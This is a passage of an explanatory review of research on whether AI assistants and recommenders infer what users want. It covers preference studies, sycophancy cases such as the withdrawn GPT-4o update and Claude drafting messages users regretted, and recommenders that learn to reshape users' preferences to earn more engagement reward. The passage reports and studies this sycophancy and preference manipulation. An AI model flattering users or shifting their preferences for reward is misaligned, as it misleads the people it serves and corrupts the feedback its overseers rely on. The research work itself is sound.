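The sliders would be a weak standard even if the text measures were perfect. Participants could raise one slider without lowering another, and they gave factuality and helpfulness average scores of 89 and 90 out of 100. Some gave all seven qualities the same score. A fixed budget, like the ten coins in the study of news feeds, would have made them choose between qualities. Participants also used the sliders only once, so nobody knows whether they would have set them the same way a month later.

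### Why personal information added so little

Chen and colleagues also tested whether knowing something about a person helps predict which of two answers they will rate higher. A pooled model that used no personal information got 65.8% of pairs right. Adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy. Adding what people had written about their other conversations, which was among the most useful personal information, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the pooled model with a more flexible one that also used no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

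Participants differed consistently in how much they favored longer answers. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers.

Identifying these people is difficult because each person supplied only about 15 independent comparisons between answers, from which the researchers tried to estimate how that person weighed 12 features. When they estimated the weights separately from two halves of a person's conversations, the average correlation between the results was 0.02. The correlation was hardly higher for simulated participants with real and lasting differences in taste, at 0.04 for length. Extrapolating from that figure with the standard formula relating a test's length to its reliability suggests that an assistant would need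 roughly 150 such conversations with one person to estimate their taste for length with a reliability of 0.70. Many people chat with an assistant that often, but they seldom rate four answers to the same request.

The gain of 0.13 points is also hard to judge. The analysis has no measure of how often people would rank the same two answers the same way on another day, so we don't know how much improvement was possible.

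### People who came back after two years

In 2025, 530 of PRISM's participants returned for a follow-up study, PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues showed each of them a few sentences they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave and asked whether the text still reflected their preferences, and 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed. The share who used chatbots every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3% over the same period, so most participants' preferences apparently changed little even as the group gained experience with chatbots.

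The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems, because showing people their old answer encourages them to agree with it. They wrote the text, so rejecting it means admitting that they have changed or got it wrong. Many of the statements probably suit almost anyone, since few people would reject a wish for honest and helpful answers. People may also accept the old text as close enough even if they would have written something quite different from scratch. The experiments on choice blindness suggest that some people would even accept a statement they never wrote.

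Participants' edits give some reason to be suspicious. When offered the chance to change the text, 46.8% did so. At least 39% of participants must therefore have changed a text they hadn't rejected, and nearly all of them had said it reflected their preferences. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, but it took an average of 121 single-character changes to turn the old text into the new one. That is about twenty words, which could be a whole sentence in a text of two to five sentences.

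The researchers also compared the themes in the old and new texts. Only requests for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people. But participants started from their old text, so every old theme stayed in unless they deleted it.

A better test would have people write a new statement before seeing the old one, and would show some of them a stranger's statement as a control.

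PRISM-X's blind comparison of four chatbots also shows how much a person's own ratings add to training. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated conversations with the chatbot trained on everyone's ratings together 4.3 points higher than those with the generic one. The chatbot that also learned which participant gave each rating scored 5.8 points higher than the generic one. Linking ratings to participants therefore added about 1.5 points, or a quarter of the improvement. When participants ranked the chatbots instead of rating them, the chatbots trained with and without this link did not differ reliably.

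The small gain doesn't show that people want nearly the same things on reflection, because the personal ratings were almost two years old and came from the same histories that had been too short for Chen and colleagues to recover individual tastes. The chatbot given a written description of the participant scored 3.6 points lower than the generic one, mostly because its replies were shorter. All the chatbots ran on fairly small models, and larger models may make better use of a description.

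Participants' behavior was a poor guide to which chatbot they preferred. The chatbot they wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they liked best in only about 30–39% of cases, while guessing at random among the four would be right in 25%. An assistant that treated long conversations as a sign of approval would often have been wrong.

### When people misjudge their own reasons

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, are more doubtful that people know their own preferences. They asked 50 office workers to imagine emails that a project manager might have to answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to answer them, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Each participant saw 15 pairs and picked the email in each pair that they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. Afterwards,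 they ranked the four factors by how much each had mattered to their choices.

Participants mostly wanted help with emails that took effort, but they ranked urgency first among four factors. How strongly they preferred help with an email correlated 0.60 with effort and about zero with urgency. A rule based on their ranking predicted 57.7% of their choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all four factors equally and 61.3% for a rule based on the choices themselves. Lai and colleagues call the mismatch between ranking and choices a complete inversion of preferences and advise designers to learn from behaviour instead of surveys.

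The researchers' numbers support a milder conclusion. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average, but the rule meant to represent their views gave urgency 40% of the weight and effort 30%. Giving each factor four points for a first place, three for a second and so on would make the weights about 29% and 28%, much closer to the equal weights that predicted better. The winning rule also had an advantage, because the researchers derived its weights from the same choices they used to compare the rules.

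Urgency may have affected whether participants wanted help, even though the correlation was zero. Participants seemed keener on help with urgent emails when the request was routine than when it was unusual. This difference was not statistically significant, but 16 imaginary emails give little power to detect it. If urgency makes people hand over routine emails but keep unusual ones for themselves, the two effects would cancel out in the average.

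The researchers also compared the reasons people gave while choosing with their reflections afterwards. Urgency appeared in 20% of the reasons and 66% of the reflections, largely because a typical reflection covered 2.8 themes and a typical reason only one. As a share of all the themes people mentioned, urgency rose only from about 20% to 24%, so the gap is weak evidence that people misremembered their reasons.

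Even a large gap between people's choices and their rankings wouldn't show what they want on reflection. The study takes their choices between imaginary emails as correct and counts the ranking as wrong where it differs, but people made both quickly. A project manager who thought longer might decide to write the difficult emails herself, because her judgement matters most there, and leave the urgent routine ones to the AI.

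### Accurate inferences that people reject

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The researchers' software produced these inferences, so the study tested what a language model can conclude, not what ChatGPT had stored. Each participant explored the results for about 15 minutes, then rated around twelve inferences about topics such as their goals, interests and relationships. Participants chose half of the inferences they rated, and the software chose the rest from those it judged most sensitive.

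Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate. The Barnum effect may have raised this figure, because the test resembles asking "Does this profile describe you?" and the researchers did not mix in inferences about other people. But participants could trace each inference to the messages behind it, so they had more evidence to judge by than the students in Forer's experiment did.

The study's most useful finding is that people can accept an inference as true without wanting the system to have it. Participants saw little use in 23 of the 166 accurate inferences (14%). One person, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, did not want it to remember anything about family. Fifteen accurate inferences, including one about gender identity, made people uncomfortable.

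Another 22 inferences were wrong and made people uncomfortable. In one case, the software treated a detail from a job description that the participant had pasted in as a fact about the participant. In another, it treated a single request as a habit, which is the same kind of error as showing someone illness videos for months after they worried about an illness for two weeks.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. On a five-point scale, participants rated their comfort at an average of 3.75 for the company running the assistant, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for other companies' tools that act on a user's behalf. In the case of the worried friend, an assistant might correctly note that "a close friend had a cancer scare", but the user could still object if it passed this to an insurance comparison tool. A check therefore needs to cover whether an inference is true and, separately,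 whether the person wants the system to use it for a particular purpose.

### When approval is misleading

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days even though test users had liked it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main signal that had limited this behaviour.

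Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but automated tests generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company went with the users' response and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

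This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it gives no figures for the ratings. Because the company made several changes at once, outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI also doesn't report asking the users who had liked the model whether they still liked it a week later. The episode shows that users' approval can lead a developer to release something it soon regrets, but not that those users changed their minds.

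PRISM-X provides experimental evidence of a similar tendency. Training chatbots on people's ratings made them more flattering and more inclined to act like friends, according to another AI model that scored the conversations. Participants gave higher ratings to chatbots that did more of either, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Each extra point of flattery on a ten-point scale went with 2.25 more rating points. Participants also rewarded specific answers, which went with a larger increase of 4.88 points.

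Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. They first tested accuracy by having a simulated user repeatedly press each version to accept wrong answers to factual questions. They then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with a randomly assigned version. The table shows ratings on a five-point scale as differences from the version that put accuracy first.

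| Instructions to the model | Correct answers after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Be supportive and disagree gently | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Agree even at the cost of accuracy | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the most accurate version lowest. Their ratings barely distinguished the other three, even though one of them gave up nearly every correct answer. A developer relying on these ratings alone would have had no reason to prefer the ordinary model to the one that agreed with almost anything.

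However, nobody in the study rated a wrong answer, because it measured accuracy on factual questions but collected ratings from discussions of policy, where there was often no correct answer. The accurate version may also have sounded colder. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, so people might have liked a warm assistant that disagreed with them just as much. The lower-rated version also did not clearly help people more. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions.

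People became less confident in their opinion in 14% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 4% for the ordinary model. They might have rated these discussions differently later, because losing confidence can be unpleasant at the time but welcome afterwards. The researchers collected ratings only straight after each conversation, so they can't tell whether people came to welcome it.

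### Regret after acting on an answer

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The tool looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. In some, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". In others, it wrote romantic messages and advised users when to send them, and users appeared to send them word for word. Some users returned to say how things turned out.

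Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. But the technology news site The Decoder reports that approval was below average in conversations with signs that users had actually adopted such a value judgement or taken such an action. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and told it "it wasn't me".

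This fits the idea that people approve of an answer at first and think worse of it once they have used it, but the data don't follow the same people over time. Users whose messages were well received had less reason to come back and report it, and those who came back upset were likely to press thumbs-down. We therefore can't tell what share of the users who liked an answer later regretted it. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may have a lasting wish to let an assistant decide for them. A person could hold that preference on reflection, but a tool that reads transcripts can't determine whether they do.

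### Second opinions and considered preferences

None of these studies tested all four conditions that a considered preference must meet, and most compared one quick opinion with another.

| Study | What it compared with the first answer or rating | How close this came to a considered preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Ratings of actual answers | A second quick opinion |
| Kirk and colleagues | The person's view of their own statement 22 months later | Endorsed when shown back, but without new facts or trade-offs |
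| Lai and colleagues | A ranking of reasons after choosing | A second opinion about imaginary choices |
| Monteiro and colleagues | The person's view of each inference and the messages behind it | Partly informed, but asked only once |
| OpenAI | The company's judgement after release | A second opinion, mostly from other people |
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy on a different task | No second opinion from the users |
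| Sharma and colleagues | Regret that some users expressed after acting | Informed by consequences, but only from users who volunteered it |

The users who regretted their messages knew the most, because they had seen what the messages led to. But regret can be a reaction to bad luck. Someone who sends an honest letter and gets a cruel reply may wish they had never written, even though the letter said exactly what they wanted to say. A user who feels that the words were never their own would still object if the reply had been kind. Researchers who ask people about regret should find out whether they object to the message or to its outcome.

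## When the system has shaped the preferences it is checked against

Suppose a recommender infers in January that the bus driver wants true crime five nights a week, and fills his feed to match. In July, researchers interview him twice and tell him what the videos do to his sleep, and he still says he wants five nights. The inference agrees with his considered preference, but the system may have created that preference. He may have wanted five nights all along, or he may have wanted two in January and come to want five because of six months of that feed.

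In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) add a third possibility, that users changed for reasons of their own. They point out that the three become hard to tell apart when a system keeps learning from its users.

Agreement rates, corrected correlations and normalised accuracy can be the same in all three cases. A preference that came from the feed can also persist from one interview to the next, and after the user has learned every relevant fact. Swapping profiles between users may not distinguish the cases either. If a system pushes each user towards whatever it first guessed about them, each profile will eventually fit its owner better than it fits anyone else.

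An induced preference shift is a change in a person's preferences caused by the system's outputs. To detect one, researchers need to know what the person would have wanted without the system, and they can't learn that by interviewing the person after they have used it.

### Why a system can gain from changing its users

Platforms increasingly train recommenders to maximise engagement over long periods, usually with reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring more reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that such a system earns more reward when its users' preferences become easier to satisfy. Users are easier to satisfy when their choices are predictable, and they may also engage more if they have strong tastes or like subjects on which the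 platform has many videos. By contrast, when a recommender picks each video only for its immediate chance of a click, what the viewer will want next month doesn't affect its score.

An invented example shows why the length of the period matters. A viewer finishes 60% of the cooking videos in his feed. If the system switches him to true crime, he finishes only 40% of the videos for the first ten weeks, but then he acquires the taste and finishes 90%. With the same number of videos each week, the totals over T weeks are proportional to

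cooking: 0.6 × T

true crime: 0.4 × 10 + 0.9 × (T − 10) = 0.9 × T − 5

The totals are equal at about 17 weeks. A system that counts only the next few weeks does better with cooking, while one that counts a whole year gets about a third more finished videos by changing the viewer's taste. It can learn to do this without being programmed to, by trying both approaches on enough viewers and comparing the rewards.

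In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues named this kind of effect "auto-induced distributional shift", because a learning system changes the population that supplies its data. One proposed remedy, which Carroll and colleagues trace partly to that work, is to keep recommenders short-sighted. This removes the reward for changing people, but people can still change. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath's *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2025) analyses a recommender that assumes its users' preferences are fixed, although users are drawn towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions the recommender still learns what the population prefers, but it can polarise its users if it mostly repeats recommendations that have worked and rarely tries others.

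Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, has a related model in which people first grow to like a style and later tire of it. A recommender that keeps showing one genre gives the viewer more chances to pick that genre, and the picks then seem to confirm the recommendation. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium (Salvador, 2026, *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*).

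All of this is theory. It shows that a system can benefit from shaping its users' preferences, or can shape them by accident, but it doesn't show how often either happens. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Why no version of the user is a neutral judge

If the system has changed the driver's preferences, someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later ones count. Suppose researchers could ask him to rate two feeds out of ten, once as he was in January and once as he would be after six months of true crime.

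| | The driver in January | The driver after six months of true crime |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the January mix | 6 | 3 |
| Move the feed to true crime | 2 | 9 |

Each version of the driver prefers the feed that suits him. Adding up the scores puts true crime ahead by 11 to 9, but this counts the preferences of a version who exists only if the system creates him. Ignoring that version permanently rules out any change the driver would have rejected in January.

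*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) treats a person's preferences as part of the situation that the system's actions can alter. According to Kanwal and Tran's summary of its main result in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), existing training methods already favour one version of the user over another. Learning from a person's demonstrations favours earlier preferences, training on ratings favours the judgements people make after an interaction, and most recommenders favour whatever engages people in the moment.

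Kanwal and Tran (2024) also consider a cautious rule: a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every version of the user. The rule forbids moving the driver to true crime because that lowers his January score from 6 to 2. But it would also forbid gradually introducing him to classical music if he disliked it at first, even if he later came to love it. They conclude that the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

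Evaluators therefore have to state whose preferences they use in a check. When they report that an inference matches what users want, they should also report when they measured those preferences and what the users had been watching until then.

### Estimating a shift before it happens

Carroll and colleagues propose that before a platform releases a new recommender, it should forecast how the recommender would change users. The platform trains a model on records of the lists it has shown people and the items they picked. The model estimates each person's preferences at the next step from everything that person has seen and chosen so far.

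Nobody can observe those preferences directly, so the method connects them to choices through an assumed rule, a version of the logit model used for trade-off choices. Training adjusts the estimated preferences until, combined with this rule, they predict the choices people made.

The platform can then simulate the new recommender. The simulation shows a simulated user a list, samples a choice, adds it to the user's history and estimates the user's preferences again. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible futures for each user, and running it with several recommenders lets the platform compare the futures under each one.

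A forecast doesn't show whether a shift is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a few "safe shifts" that they more or less trust, and treat large departures from these as a reason to investigate. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is how preferences would develop if the user saw random recommendations, which the researchers use to approximate having no recommender.

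The distance is the value of the chosen items according to the preferences the recommender produces, minus their value according to the trusted preferences, added up over time. For example, suppose each taste and each item is an arrow of length one, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the taste's. If a recommender turns a user's taste by 60 degrees and then serves items that match the new taste perfectly, each item is worth 1 to the changed user and cos 60° = 0.5 to the original one, so the distance grows by 0.5 with each item.

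To discourage such shifts, the platform can train the recommender to score well by the user's current preferences, their initial ones and those they would have had with random recommendations. The table shows how recommenders did over ten steps when the researchers trained and scored them with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked.

| Value of the items according to | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
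|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but the items it recommended had no value under the users' initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender had the same problem to a lesser degree. The penalty largely removed the problem but cut engagement by about 30%, which a platform might not consider the "slight expense" the paper describes.

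The researchers simulated every user in these tests. They designed the users to adopt more convenient preferences over time, and chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would have an incentive to exploit this. The tests therefore show that the method can detect a known kind of shift, but not that real recommenders cause one. The researchers also scored the recommenders using only the learned model, as a real platform would have to. The model still rated the penalised recommenders well above the others, but it overestimated the dangerous one, putting its items' value to the original users at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08.

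The random baseline also isn't fully neutral. In the simulation, the preferences of users given random recommendations drifted too, in the opposite direction from those of users with trained recommenders. A real person shown random videos every night might mostly learn to dislike the app.

### Displayed predictions and later ratings

Experiments show that a system can change the answers researchers later judge it against. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review studies in which they showed people a predicted rating and then asked for their own. They had secretly raised or lowered some of the predictions. On a five-star scale, each star they added to the prediction raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars on average.

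The effect appeared for films, television programmes, songs and jokes. It appeared even when people had just watched the programme, so it did not depend on hazy memories. It also persisted when people named their own price for songs they had just sampled, with an extra star in the predicted rating raising the price by almost 20%.

This makes a poor prediction look better than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars, but the platform displays a prediction of 5. If the effect is proportional, the viewer gives the film 3 + 0.35 × 2 = 3.7 stars. Displaying the prediction has reduced its measured error from 2 stars to 1.3, or by about a third.

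The researchers call this "preference pollution", but that name may overstate the effect. A higher rating can mean that the person enjoyed the film more, or only that the displayed number affected how they converted their enjoyment into stars. The prices suggest that the effect is not limited to star ratings, although people also had the number in mind when they gave those prices. Adomavicius and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested whether the effect lasts even a day.

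They did find that the effect depends on how a platform displays its recommendations. All seven ways of displaying a predicted rating produced it, but it was smaller with graphics than with numbers. A list of top recommendations without ratings had no discernible effect on later judgements. Anyone running a check can avoid much of the problem by asking people for their views before they see a score, or by testing a system that never displays one.

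Asking users whether the system influenced them is less reliable. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge products they might buy for a friend. Participants judged each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews, and a third time after seeing the other source. For some products, the researchers had reversed the summary's content, so that a "fast" autofocus became a "slow" one.

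People's judgements moved in the direction of the summary, and moved more when they saw it before the reviews. They consistently said the reviews were more helpful, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. The purchases were imaginary, and judging a dog leash for a friend is very different from forming a taste. But the study detected influence that people underestimated, because it recorded their judgements before and after each source instead of asking them afterwards what had influenced them.

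### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

Longer experiments with assistants are rare. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 1,364 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, a challenging one that questioned what they said, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

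Each week, participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. The preference for close friends and family over AI was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the sycophantic group would lean more towards AI than a randomly chosen member of the neutral group about 55% of the time.

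The 0.37 points is a difference between groups, not a fall from where people started. The first survey asked about AI chatbots in general and the weekly ones asked about the participant's own chatbot, so the answers can't be compared directly over time. Random assignment makes this less of a problem, because the groups should have started out alike. A bigger limitation is that people without an AI answered only the first and last surveys, so the weekly figures measure only the added effect of flattery among people who were already using an AI.

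Participants in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points against 5.70), though they spent about as much time with other people. Feeling understood by the AI could statistically account for 59% of the difference in where people would seek advice, but the researchers did not assign that feeling at random, so it may not be a cause.

The result may mean that participants came to want something different from an adviser. They may instead have wanted to feel understood all along, and learned that this AI made them feel that way. In that case, only their view of how to satisfy their deeper preference changed.

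In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people briefly try all three styles and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. Together, the two experiments suggest how an assistant could produce evidence that seems to confirm its own inference, though neither tested the whole process. The assistant might infer from such choices that most people want affirmation and give them more of it. If a survey weeks later showed that those people had become more willing to bring it their problems, the developer might take this as proof that the original inference was right.

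### Designs that can detect shaping

The simplest safeguard is to measure preferences before exposure. A platform can interview people when they sign up, or before it switches on a new feature, and keep the answers. If the driver said "two nights" in January and "five" in July, the July answer can't be evidence that the system was right in January. But he might have changed anyway, perhaps because a colleague got him interested in a famous case. Most new users also arrive with tastes that other platforms have already influenced.

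Researchers can account for changes that would have happened anyway by using a holdout group of users whom the platform randomly chooses not to give the system or feature. Both groups hear the same news and age at the same rate, so a later difference too large to be chance is due to the system. If shaping takes months, the groups must stay separate for months. Holdout users must also keep answering questions about a service they may find worse, and the comparison becomes less reliable if the bored ones leave.

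The platform must show the holdout group some other feed, and the measured shift in preferences depends on which one it chooses. A recommender might raise interest in true crime a great deal compared with a chronological feed, but hardly at all compared with last year's recommender. Holdout users may also hear about true crime from friends who have the recommender, which would make the estimated shift too small.

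It is too late to use either design with people who have used a system for years. Researchers can instead ask a random half of them to stop using it for a while. In the experiment that paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, those who left became slightly happier and less politically polarised, which suggests that using Facebook had been sustaining part of the polarisation. If the driver's interest fades during a month without the app, the feed was sustaining it. If the interest lasts, he may have had it before he used the app, or he may have got it from the app and kept it after he stopped.

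In all these designs, someone independent of the platform should ask the questions, without showing people any scores, profiles or suggestions from the system. This prevents the system from affecting answers during the interview, but doesn't remove any influence it had in the preceding months. A platform could have an outside team interview both its users and its holdout group, without telling the interviewers which group each person is in.

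The studies of displayed ratings suggest planting a false inference as a more direct test. With users' consent to this kind of experiment, a platform could pick two harmless topics that they like equally, such as gardening and woodwork, then choose one at random for each user and treat it as that user's favourite for two months. If users then prefer the topic picked for them, the system can produce agreement with an inference that had no basis. The size of that preference would also show how much agreement to discount elsewhere.

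### An example with a holdout group

Suppose 40% of a platform's users are interested in a topic at the start of the year. The platform introduces a new recommender but withholds it from a random group. Six months later, independent interviewers find that 58% of users with the new recommender are interested, compared with 45% of those without it. The recommender has inferred that 60% of its users are interested.

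| | Start of the year | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the recommender | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| Holdout group | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Induced by the recommender | | | 13 points |

Interest would have risen by 5 points anyway, so the recommender caused the other 13. If each group has 1,000 people, the 95% confidence interval for the recommender's effect runs from about 9 to 17 points. With 100 people in each group, it runs from about −1 to 27, so the platform couldn't rule out that the recommender had no effect.

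The inference of 60% is 2 points off what users now say and 15 points off the holdout group's figure. It accurately describes users as they are now, which may be all the platform needs for tonight's feed, but it is badly wrong about what people would want without the recommender. If the platform reports the 2-point error as proof that it "knows what people want", it ignores that its own recommender shifted those preferences by 13 points towards the inference.

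The comparison doesn't identify which users changed. Of every 100 people with the recommender, 58 are interested, and at least 13 of those 58 (22%) would not have been interested without it. The share could be much higher if the recommender also put other people off the topic. In the most extreme case that fits the numbers, it created interest in 55 people and destroyed it in 42. Asking the same people before and after would narrow this range but not reduce it to a single figure, because nobody can observe the same person both with the recommender and without it.

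Researchers should compare the spread of answers in each group as well as the average. A recommender that makes half its users more favorable to a political party and the other half more hostile to it could leave the average unchanged.

### Why a shift need not be harmful

Teachers, friends, novels and good music recommendations all change what people want. Amy Russell's interest in ADHD may well have come from her TikTok feed, and she is glad of the diagnosis it led to. In a comparison with a holdout group, many such cases would still have counted as evidence of the platform's influence.

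Ashton and Franklin object to the penalty for departing from safe shifts because some people want their tastes to change and would be pleased if a recommender changed them. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that slowly won him over with good recipes would shift his preferences, and a system that avoided doing so would leave him with a preference he doesn't want. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

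The 13-point change in the example could therefore come from documentaries that taught people something they hadn't known or from a feed that wore down their resistance. The percentages are the same in both cases, so researchers need some other standard to judge the change.

### Asking earlier and later selves

One option is for researchers to ask people before exposure whether they would welcome becoming more interested in a topic, and to ask them afterwards whether they are glad it happened.

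| | The later self is glad | The later self regrets it |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self would have welcomed it | Someone who wanted to get into jazz now loves it | Someone who wanted to follow politics more closely now can't stop checking the news |
| The earlier self would have refused | The driver, who wanted two nights of true crime, is content with five | Someone who wanted nothing to do with betting now follows tips every day and is ashamed of it |

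A system that changes people thoroughly enough will also change how they judge the change, so relying only on their later judgment is risky. But relying only on their earlier judgment would rule out most education, since a pupil who finds poetry pointless can't yet appreciate what the teacher is offering. There is a strong case that a change is legitimate if people approve of it both beforehand and afterward, and the platform can hardly justify a change they object to both times.

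The driver and the pupil who comes to love poetry belong in the same cell, because both were unwilling at first and are now content. Researchers could also describe the change to the holdout group and ask whether they would want it for themselves. These people are the same age as the users and have lived through the same months, but the recommender hasn't shaped their judgement. They also haven't had the experience that might have persuaded them, so their view is useful evidence but not decisive.

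### Preferences about how preferences change

The driver and the pupil may have changed through different processes. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish ordinary preference change from permissible change and from manipulation. They argue that people have preferences about their own preferences, as in Frankfurt's account, and also about the process that forms them. Most people welcome changes that come from learning or practice and object to changes from hidden techniques or addiction. One reason Franklin and colleagues give, from the philosopher Ben Colburn, is that people who don't know about the process can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference.

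This suggests a test that compares people's accounts of how they came to want something with experimental results. The pupil can probably explain what changed her mind. The driver may say that he got interested in a few cases, while the holdout group shows that most people like him became interested only when videos started by themselves. But the test is strict, because people underestimate many ordinary influences. Wang and colleagues' participants underestimated the effect of a paragraph about a camera, and if every underestimated influence counted as manipulation, so would most advertising and much friendly advice.

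Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users for consent beforehand. Film classifications already warn viewers about a film's content, and a recommender could tell the driver that people who watch this series tend to want more true crime afterwards. To do this, the platform has to know the effect of its recommendations, which the simulations are meant to forecast and holdout groups can measure. People wouldn't put up with being asked before every video, so in practice they would have to consent to broad kinds of change.

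The proposal also has a weakness, as its authors admit, because a system could first change people's preferences about change and then do what those people had come to permit. Researchers can guard against this by recording those preferences before exposure and asking the holdout group the same questions later. They should also record how strongly people hold these preferences. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak wish to have different tastes shouldn't automatically override a strong liking. Ashton and Franklin note that someone can feel guilty about enjoying a film without wanting to stop.

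### The five limits in Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas. They propose that a system may try to improve a person's well-being only within five limits on how it changes that person.

| Limit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system doesn't set the person's short-term wants against their longer-term goals and values |
| Reflective endorsement | The person as they are at the end approves of the path that led there |
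| Bounded influence | Preferences stay within a set distance of where a baseline would have taken them |
| Epistemic integrity | The factual errors behind the person's preferences don't grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

The paper reports no experiments and sets no thresholds, so each limit still needs a way to measure it. Reflective endorsement relies on the later self alone, so it has the problem described above. The other limits are meant to compensate for this, and of those, a holdout group could test only bounded influence.

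Its result depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with what a human tutor would have achieved, instead of with no intervention. Suppose the topic in the earlier example is chemistry, and a good tutor would have raised interest to 56%. The same recommender then exceeds its baseline by 2 points instead of 13. This seems right for chemistry, but whoever picks the baseline largely decides how much influence counts as excessive. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when people's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination.

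The formula has two further problems. One part of it caps the gap between the person and the baseline at each moment, although the paper describes that part as a limit on how quickly preferences may shift. The cap treats a slow drift and a sudden jump alike if they reach the same gap. To limit speed, the formula would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The formula also compares expected preferences, so if a platform applied it to all its users at once, shifts in opposite directions would cancel out and polarisation could pass unnoticed.

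Epistemic integrity is easier to test. Researchers can quiz people on relevant facts before and after they use a system, and give the holdout group the same quiz. If the driver now wrongly believes that murders are rising in his city, his stronger interest in true crime rests partly on an error, and correcting it may reverse the change. Kanwal and Tran cite their earlier research, in which students changed their preferences about how to study after learning that some popular theories of education were false. This limit doesn't settle cases where a person's beliefs are accurate and only their tastes have changed.

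The experiment with the sycophantic AI lacks some of the measurements needed to apply these standards. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 other people what support they would want in a difficult situation, and those people considered emotional support much more important from someone close to them than from an AI. That makes it doubtful that participants would have welcomed a shift towards AI beforehand, but it is indirect evidence because the answers came from other people. The main results also don't show whether participants were glad of the shift afterwards, or whether they would have resisted it if someone had told them at the start that an agreeable chatbot might have this effect.

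## Acting when the inference and the check disagree

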